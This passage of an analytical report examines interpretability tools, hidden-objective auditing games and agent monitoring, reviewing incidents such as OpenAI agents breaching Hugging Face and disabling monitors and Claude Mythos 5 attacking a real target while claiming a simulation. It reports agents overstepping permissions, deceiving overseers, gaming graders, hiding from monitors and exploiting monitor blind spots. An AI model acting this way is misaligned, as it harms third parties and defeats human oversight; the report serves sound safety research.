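However, the descriptions often contain false details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from the text before the couplet, but the phrase wasn't there. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Reading the text can verify claims about it, but not claims about what the model was thinking. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it may infer things from an activation that the original model never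 inferred.

These tools can still reveal things that a model doesn't write. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, though it never wrote this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs 26% of the time on a standard set of coding problems and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. Finding no signs of suspicion is less informative. In a test involving blackmail, the method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it outright. This was partly because researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

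### The template lens

The template lens compares an activation with those that usually come just before a particular word. Gurnee and colleagues began with about 12,700 common words. For each one, they had Claude write short passages that lead naturally to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model being studied on these passages and averaged its activations at the final position. From this average they calculated a template for the word:

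template = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_word − μ)

Here μ_word is the average activation before the word, and μ is the average across all the words. Subtracting μ removes what the passages have in common. Σ describes how the numbers in the activations vary together, and in effect dividing by it stops the most variable numbers from dominating. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

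Researchers then score a new activation by how closely it matches each template. A high score for "perhaps" means the activation resembles those that normally precede "perhaps", even if the model goes on to write "certainly".

The scores can mislead in several ways. In early layers, the lens sometimes shows the model's eventual answer instead of the steps towards it. A few words score highly almost everywhere, for no apparent reason, and researchers remove them. Even in the final layer, the word the model was about to write was among the ten highest-scoring words only 67% of the time. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which tried to reproduce a related lens on a much older model, adds that a lens can seem accurate just by favouring common tokens such as commas.

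In an outside test, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave five open models 2,400 sentences to complete. Each required an unstated intermediate idea, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". The template lens placed the idea in its top ten for 21.7% of the sentences, compared with 54.5% for the better version of the researchers' own new lens. When they added the right idea to the new lens's list of candidates, it made the top ten 80% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Much of the difficulty is therefore in thinking of the right concept to look for, and an auditor searching for an unknown aim can't be sure of doing that.

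### What the tools showed about Mythos 5

Anthropic used both tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. Where the model called the internet simulated in its reasoning, the template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The model had written no such words there. Of 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, 44 (19%) had autoencoder descriptions suggesting something was real. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, the description referred to a real one.

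Anthropic also examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". But Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued afterwards. The descriptions may therefore summarise the text rather than reveal a motive.

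The company called this evidence weak because autoencoder descriptions can be invented and the template lens only scores single words. It gave more weight to cases where both tools pointed to the same concept. That is reasonable, but both tools read the same activations, from a model looking at real web pages. A description containing the word "real" might reflect how the page looked rather than a hidden belief. The 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate for a model looking at a convincing fake.

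The internal research model produced a similar signal in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target and then continued anyway. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but there may have been very few of these. If there were only 15, for example, a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from all of them nearly half the time by chance.

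Stronger evidence that the internet was real had changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, so even a correct reading of its beliefs might not have predicted its actions. Anthropic says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its tools for examining the model's internals, because researchers have more experience interpreting the former.

### Auditing games

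Nobody knows what Mythos 5 really believed, so the incident can't show how accurate the tools are. Researchers can test accuracy with auditing games, in which they plant an objective in a model and ask auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They trained it on fictional research describing biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model learned to act on many of these supposed biases and to conceal why.

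Three of the four human teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth had neither. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, since searching the training data helped a great deal.

AI auditors later made it possible to repeat the game many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. Interpretability and a tool for searching the training data were both important. But the sparse autoencoder worked only when its own training data included the documents about the fictional research, so it may have been mainly another way to search those documents.

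Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore removed access to the training data and built their tools from general text. Auditors with natural language autoencoders found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without them found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual quirks, such as the one involving chocolate, but not what connected them.

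This is a real gain, though the auditors still missed the objective in at least 85% of attempts. The researchers had chosen a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature, and autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded no mention of reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI auditor investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was correct.

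| Test | Auditor without the extra tools | Auditor with them |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model game, natural language autoencoders added | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| *AuditBench*, easier models, internal tools added (average) | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| *AuditBench*, models trained on example conversations, internal tools added (average) | About 34% | About 34% |
| *AuditBench*, all models, best questioning tool added | 35.5% | 58.0% |

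The best tool for questioning used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the suspect model's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model, and one attempt to make models more honest by altering their activations cut the auditor's success to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate clues that the auditor ignored, lost among irrelevant ones or failed to turn into the right guess. *AuditBench* did not include natural language autoencoders and used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as its auditor, so better tools and auditors might change the ranking.

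*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors who relied on questioning did much better when a model's reasoning openly mentioned its bias, with a correlation of 0.79 between their success and such openness. Questioning is therefore weaker for models that reveal nothing in writing. Internal tools would be most valuable for these models, but it is also hardest to show that the tools work on them.

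All of these games also gave auditors a definite behaviour to find, whereas ordinary training might produce a vaguer tendency, or several that conflict.

### The disagreement over prospects

In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a race between understanding models and making them more powerful. He thought it unacceptable for people not to understand how such important systems work, and set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems through interpretability by 2027. That year is about to begin, and the results of the auditing games are still far from the goal.

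Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders, a leading interpretability method, could detect harmful intent in users' requests. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that simple probes on the model's raw activations worked better, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Because probes also read the model's internals, the result is evidence against sparse autoencoders but not against internal readings in general. However, probes have to be trained on labelled examples, which nobody has for an aim they haven't yet discovered.

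Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons, the units that each contribute one number to a layer's calculation, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If neurons are easier to understand than they seemed, researchers could study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder, which is expensive and may miss something. That would make Amodei's goal more plausible.

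A neuron with one main function might have others, and the behaviour that matters most for safety may be rare. A list of what each neuron does would not explain what millions of them do together.

### From understanding parts to predicting a run

Suppose a lens shows "test", "delete" and "forbidden" in the invoice agent's activations. The agent may be about to break a rule, or it may have just recalled the rule and decided to follow it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lenses show which concepts are present but not how the model connects them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* similarly notes that such lenses find the variables in a calculation but reveal little about how the model computes them.

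Long runs are also hard to examine with a natural language autoencoder, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. The Mythos 5 run contained nearly 1,900 actions. If each involved only 200 tokens, the run would total about 380,000 tokens, and investigators could examine less than 3% of it this way and would have to guess which parts mattered.

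Much of what determines a model's later actions isn't in the model yet, and faster tools would not change that. The activations at action 100 can't contain the error message a server will return at action 300, or the note another agent will leave. To forecast the run, a developer would need to know how the model responds to every situation it might meet, and which of those it will meet. Taking a reading just before an irreversible action avoids most of this difficulty, because the developer only has to predict one step.

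So far, internal readings have been most convincing when they explain behaviour that people had already noticed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

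## How well people can follow agents at work

Developers mostly follow an agent by having people read its logs and automated alerts, and they rarely look at the model's activations while it works. To stop a harmful run using logs and alerts, a company has to record what the agent does, notice the relevant actions, understand what they mean, and respond before the damage is done.

Suppose the invoice agent starts copying customers' details to an outside website at midnight. The shop's log records every command, and a monitor sends an alert a minute later. If the engineer on duty assumes the copying is a routine backup, it will continue until morning. It will also continue for some time if the engineer understands the alert at once but has no quick way to halt the run.

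In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had trouble with recording, noticing, understanding and responding, all in one incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, the evaluation with many unsolved tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated from the others and from the internet. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. They used Artifactory to set up their message board and get onto the internet. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code repositories.

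The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how many chances its staff had to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first request for help on an improvised message board | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
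| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the system and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led to an investigation, which linked OpenAI's agents to the attack |

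The records of the agents' activity were fairly good but incomplete. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later examined them with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were missing short stretches, and none gave the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although OpenAI found no effect on the logs that its monitors read.

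Noticing what the agents were doing was a bigger problem. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not run them on these evaluations. The alerts in June and July came from ordinary security and reliability tools, which react to unusual network traffic or a service that stops working. Such tools can reveal that something is wrong with a system, but not that a group of agents is working together to cheat on a test. The next alert that OpenAI reports after the one on 5 July came two weeks later, when the attack on Hugging Face was over.

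The staff who noticed something either failed to see its significance or didn't tell the people who needed to know. One team saw message-board activity in late May, and the people who handled the June alert worked out that agents were using Artifactory to communicate. But the people leading the response in early July didn't know about the board. They treated the intrusion as a security flaw, so they blocked the routes they had found, removed the exposed credentials and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. These repairs were sensible, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for ways round restrictions. They were back on the internet within about a day after testing resumed.

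OpenAI didn't make the connection when the attack became public, either. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

Staff can also recognise a behaviour without grasping its scale. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not disclosed the episode. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it considered the behaviour similar to misalignment it had already shared. Each post may have been similar, but 17,000 posts on someone else's website are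 a larger problem than one.

The response was slow even after the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's systems that afternoon, and one created a new administrator account at 16:48. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts in the early hours of the next day. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

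An engineer who had understood the situation on 8 July would have had plenty of time to switch the agents off, so their speed, though a common worry, was not the main difficulty here. About three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first leak of Hugging Face's internal data, and another 11 hours passed before they ran code on its servers. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the leak.

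### Making sense of 1,300 transcripts

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how hard such an incident is to understand even afterwards. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files in five days. They also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

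The researchers had roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning and were often many millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading full-time at 300 words a minute would need more than 50 years to read them all. The researchers therefore had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI.

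These reading agents were often unreliable. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to follow and check. One left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The reading agents also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reading agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The researchers were also relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to report on other copies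 of itself, since it had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

The researchers also made mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others.

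OpenAI's technical report and METR also emphasise different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grading program worked. Many had already obtained the right answer illegitimately and thought the grader would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Hiding the solutions better would not remove the motive that METR describes.

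METR's findings about the scale of the communication seem fairly secure. The researchers tested how complete their data were by taking a random sample of 100 messages and searching the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. Their conclusions about motives deserve less confidence because they depend more on excerpts and summaries that AI agents selected. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the reading agents' errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

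### Rare misconduct and false alarms

No company can investigate every run like this, so it needs monitors to pick out the few worth reading. Suppose customers start a million agent runs and 10 of them are seriously harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers will see about 111 false alarms for every real case, so they will mostly learn to dismiss alerts. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, reviewing them all will take about 250 hours.

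Having a second monitor re-examine the flagged runs can help a lot. If it passes on 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the harmless ones, people see about 28 alerts, of which eight are real, but the two monitors together miss two of the ten harmful runs. The gain is smaller if the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, as two built on the same model may.

False alarms add up over a long run if a monitor judges each action separately. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, about 85% of harmless runs as long as the Mythos 5 run (about 1,900 actions) would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.999^1,900). Such a monitor can also miss a harmful sequence of ordinary steps, such as opening a customer file and then a web page. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safety system around it. It created a monitor that follows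 the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction.

Searches for past misconduct can involve far more transcripts than a person could read. One of the Claude break-ins happened in January 2026 but went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Reviewing these for one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Claude reviewed them instead. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Those four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts.

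The initial pass looked for internet access, not misconduct, so the 1.9% is not a false-alarm rate. Searching this broadly is a sensible way to avoid missing cases, but the result then depends on how well Claude judged the 9.2 million transcripts. Finding all four known incidents is consistent with a detection rate for such incidents anywhere from about half to 100%. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it ran the scan, and all came from one company's exercises, so they provide little evidence of how well the scan detects unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

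Monitors can also produce few enough alerts for people to handle. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that is about 50 alerts per million, a twentieth of the number in the example above. But the number of alerts doesn't measure how many cases the monitor missed.

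### What better monitoring would have caught

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For its most capable models, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools.

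The claim is plausible because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then appealed to its goal. But OpenAI is judging its monitors on an incident it has already used to make them better at recognising this sort of behaviour, and the next incident may look different. The alert would also have had to reach someone who took it more seriously than staff took the one in June.

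Chains of thought may also become less useful to monitors. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but part of the difference could be that monitors missed more.

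Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on three of the break-ins by Claude models. An offline monitor reads transcripts after the event. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code, checks proposed actions before they run and can block them. Cyber classifiers, which Anthropic includes with its public models, look for signs of hacking.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
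|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Flags about 50% | No figure | Flags nothing |
| Auto mode | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions alone | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% | Flag over 40% |

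Anthropic concluded that its offline monitor, itself a Claude model, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the monitor was not shown this reasoning, it flagged about 50 times as many actions. By contrast, the monitor flagged the research model's incident largely because that model eventually wrote that its actions were harmful. The actions alone looked much like a normal exercise.

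In earlier experiments, OpenAI found that monitors detected reward hacking much better when they could read the model's reasoning. The Claude incidents suggest that developers should run a monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without. This would have caught all three incidents, though it would also have raised more false alarms.

Unlike offline monitors, blocking monitors can act before harm occurs. Even a perfect offline monitor could have alerted Anthropic only after Mythos 5 had published malicious software. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors, designed to stop models from escaping their sandboxes, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, but Anthropic built them only recently, and a handful of incidents is limited evidence.

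Models also respond differently to being blocked. In a limited number of replays with auto mode, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different way of doing the same thing, which auto mode also blocked. After three refusals in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to approve the action.

Blocking too readily also stops harmless work. The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise. But they would have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise just as quickly, so Anthropic does not use them in these evaluations.

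METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled before the attack on Hugging Face, noted that none of its agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

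### People as supervisors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person must also do whatever the designers could not automate, often the hardest part of the job, and gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

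Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. If a machine makes decisions faster than its operator can, or takes more into account, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

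The invoice agent's developer wrote the billing code and once knew it well. After a year of approving the agent's changes, the developer will know the code less well and so be less able to spot a subtle error. Users of Claude Code also tend to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience.

Supervising an agent is harder than supervising a chemical plant in one respect. The plant's operator knows the normal range for each temperature and pressure, but an agent's supervisor has no such range because the agent's commands differ every night. A coding agent is easier to supervise than an aircraft in that someone who is unsure about the agent can usually pause it and think, while a pilot cannot pause an aircraft.

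Evidence about people supervising AI agents is still limited. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights. They could help plan and carry out the tasks. Their involvement helped when the agent had a good plan, but they were easily misled by plans that only looked plausible. People risking their own money might have been more careful. However, METR's investigators were experts giving the work their full attention, and they still had to take much of their AI agents' analysis on trust.

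OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts reduces how much the person on duty has to understand. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing Artifactory, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if the alert had been rated severe enough.

The rule interrupts some harmless work. Suppose OpenAI applied it to all the alerts in the earlier example, and staff could clear 95% of the 1,000 false ones in time. OpenAI would then pause about 50 harmless runs to stop nine harmful ones, which seems well worth it if the harmless runs can resume afterwards. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert.

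## How often agents exceed their authority, and how serious it could become

The calculations about monitors used an illustrative rate of 10 seriously harmful agent runs in a million, because nobody has measured the real rate. Researchers and companies have published several counts of agents exceeding their authority, but each covers different behaviour in a different set of runs. Severity matters as well as frequency, because one very bad case could do more damage than all the others together.

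### What the counts cover

METR has catalogued 44 incidents, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped and deceived someone, and in five it did things that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely.

METR did not design the catalogue to measure frequency. It took 18 of the incidents from its own tests of what models can do, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Two came anonymously from companies. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more entries because it described more cases in enough detail to include, so these counts don't show whose models misbehave more often. A company that published nothing would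 have no incidents from public documents. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports a much larger count. The researchers searched the social network X for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts out of 9, and 895 scored at least 5, which requires clear evidence and no equally plausible mundane explanation. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

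The paper's category is broader than its title suggests, covering agents that openly disobeyed as well as agents that hid what they were doing. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. Opus agreed well with two human reviewers, but they compared scores on just 52 posts, which is weak support for a total that depends so heavily on the cut-off. Screenshots can also be fake, and the merging of duplicates missed some and wrongly combined some separate incidents.

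No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

Company logs provide better denominators for estimating how often agents exceed their authority. The figures Ellis reported provide one for OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents, and Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models also has one.

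| Count | Cases | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | 44 incidents | An unknown number of runs |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 incidents | 183,420 posts that looked relevant, from an unknown number of runs |
| OpenAI's monitor | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | Tens of millions of internal coding runs |
| Anthropic's search | 4 break-ins | About 481 million transcripts |

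### What rate they support

The number of incidents counted is roughly N × r × d × s, where N is the number of runs, r is the share in which the agent exceeds its authority, d is the chance that someone notices, and s is the chance that a noticed case reaches the people counting. To work out r from the count, a researcher needs the other three.

The study of posts on X has none of them. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, which is roughly the share of suspicious-looking posts that held up when checked. It doesn't measure how often agents exceed their authority, because people rarely post about an agent that did what they asked.

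The trend is more informative. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so a general rise in complaints about AI does not explain all of the increase. But neither baseline accounts for people switching from chatbots to agents, which can delete files. If agent runs tripled and users became 1.5 times as likely to post when something went wrong, the count would rise 4.5-fold even if agents behaved no differently.

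The alert rate for OpenAI's monitor can be estimated roughly. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million runs, the monitor raised a moderate alert in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90,000 of them. The true rate of misbehaviour could be lower, because some alerts came from deliberate tests, or higher, because the monitor may have missed cases. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, which is encouraging, though employees can report only what they see.

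No run triggered the highest alert. By the rule of three, this puts the rate of such cases that the monitor would recognise below about 1 in 7 million. Less than four months after Ellis reported these figures in March, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that the monitor didn't cover. The limit may have been sound for internal coding, but it didn't measure the risk in other settings.

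The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, or one in 47,000. A wider search, which added non-cyber evaluations, training environments and other logs, found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. At the UK AI Security Institute, agents acted against outsiders in about one run in 12. Each rate describes only the runs it was calculated from, so none of them can be taken as the rate for the invoice agent.

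Surveys of companies produce much more alarming numbers. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by the security firm Salt Security in which nearly half of the security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. This can be consistent with OpenAI's logs, because a company that starts 10,000 runs a year would have an even chance of at least one unauthorised action if the rate were only 1 in 14,000. Some of the suspected actions may also not have happened, and Salt Security sells protection against this kind of problem.

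No published count lets us estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary customer use. At the one large company that measured it, misbehaviour serious enough for a monitor to flag probably occurred in only a small share of runs, but a company with many runs could still see it often. It was far more frequent where agents had hacking tasks, an open internet connection and few safeguards.

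### Harm and delay in the disclosed cases

Ordinary users have suffered some of the clearest losses. In July several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted files and whole databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. These users could see what had happened as soon as they looked for their files, whereas misconduct inside AI companies has taken much longer to surface.

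Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in evaluations, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so the agents weren't very careful to hide their identity from outsiders. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The direct harm was small and fell mostly on the moderators, who lost time, and on a website that hardly anyone used.

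The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The outside researchers who uncovered the episode took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In the statement quoted by Engadget, it also argued that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security breach. US law did not require disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

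OpenAI then set up a framework for disclosing such cases and published six reports on 16 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The cases included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data. A month later the total was 19, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The total rose because OpenAI was publishing older cases, most of them from May or June.

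| OpenAI case | What happened | When | When OpenAI noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | Agents filled an outside website with thousands of messages | Spring and early summer | Weeks before disclosure, according to employees | Early September |
| Hospital data | An agent got past a government website's access controls and copied 24 years of hospital-bed data | June | August or September | Mid-October |
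| Dashboard research | An agent looking for public data accessed and changed internal systems | June | August or September | Mid-October |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | An agent paid for something with funds that testers had not given it | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Automated grader | A model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | Within ten days | By 16 October |

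OpenAI rated the hospital and dashboard cases "critical". The hospital case involved bed statistics rather than patients' records, so the damage may have been slight, but the agent had wondered in its chain of thought whether what it was doing was ethical and carried on. In the wallet case, the model asked itself whether it had permission, reasoned that the details were public and the money could be "stolen anytime", and eventually decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A monitor reading the reasoning as it was written should have had evidence to flag in both the hospital and wallet cases.

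The October case surfaced within ten days, while the June cases took two or three months. By October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which may explain the difference, but one case is weak evidence.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the agencies, but Cross reports that one case involved a false murder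 tip to Philadelphia police.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. That may be right about what happened, but the harm from a false murder tip depends mainly on how the police respond, which neither the agent nor Anthropic controlled.

### Four routes to catastrophe

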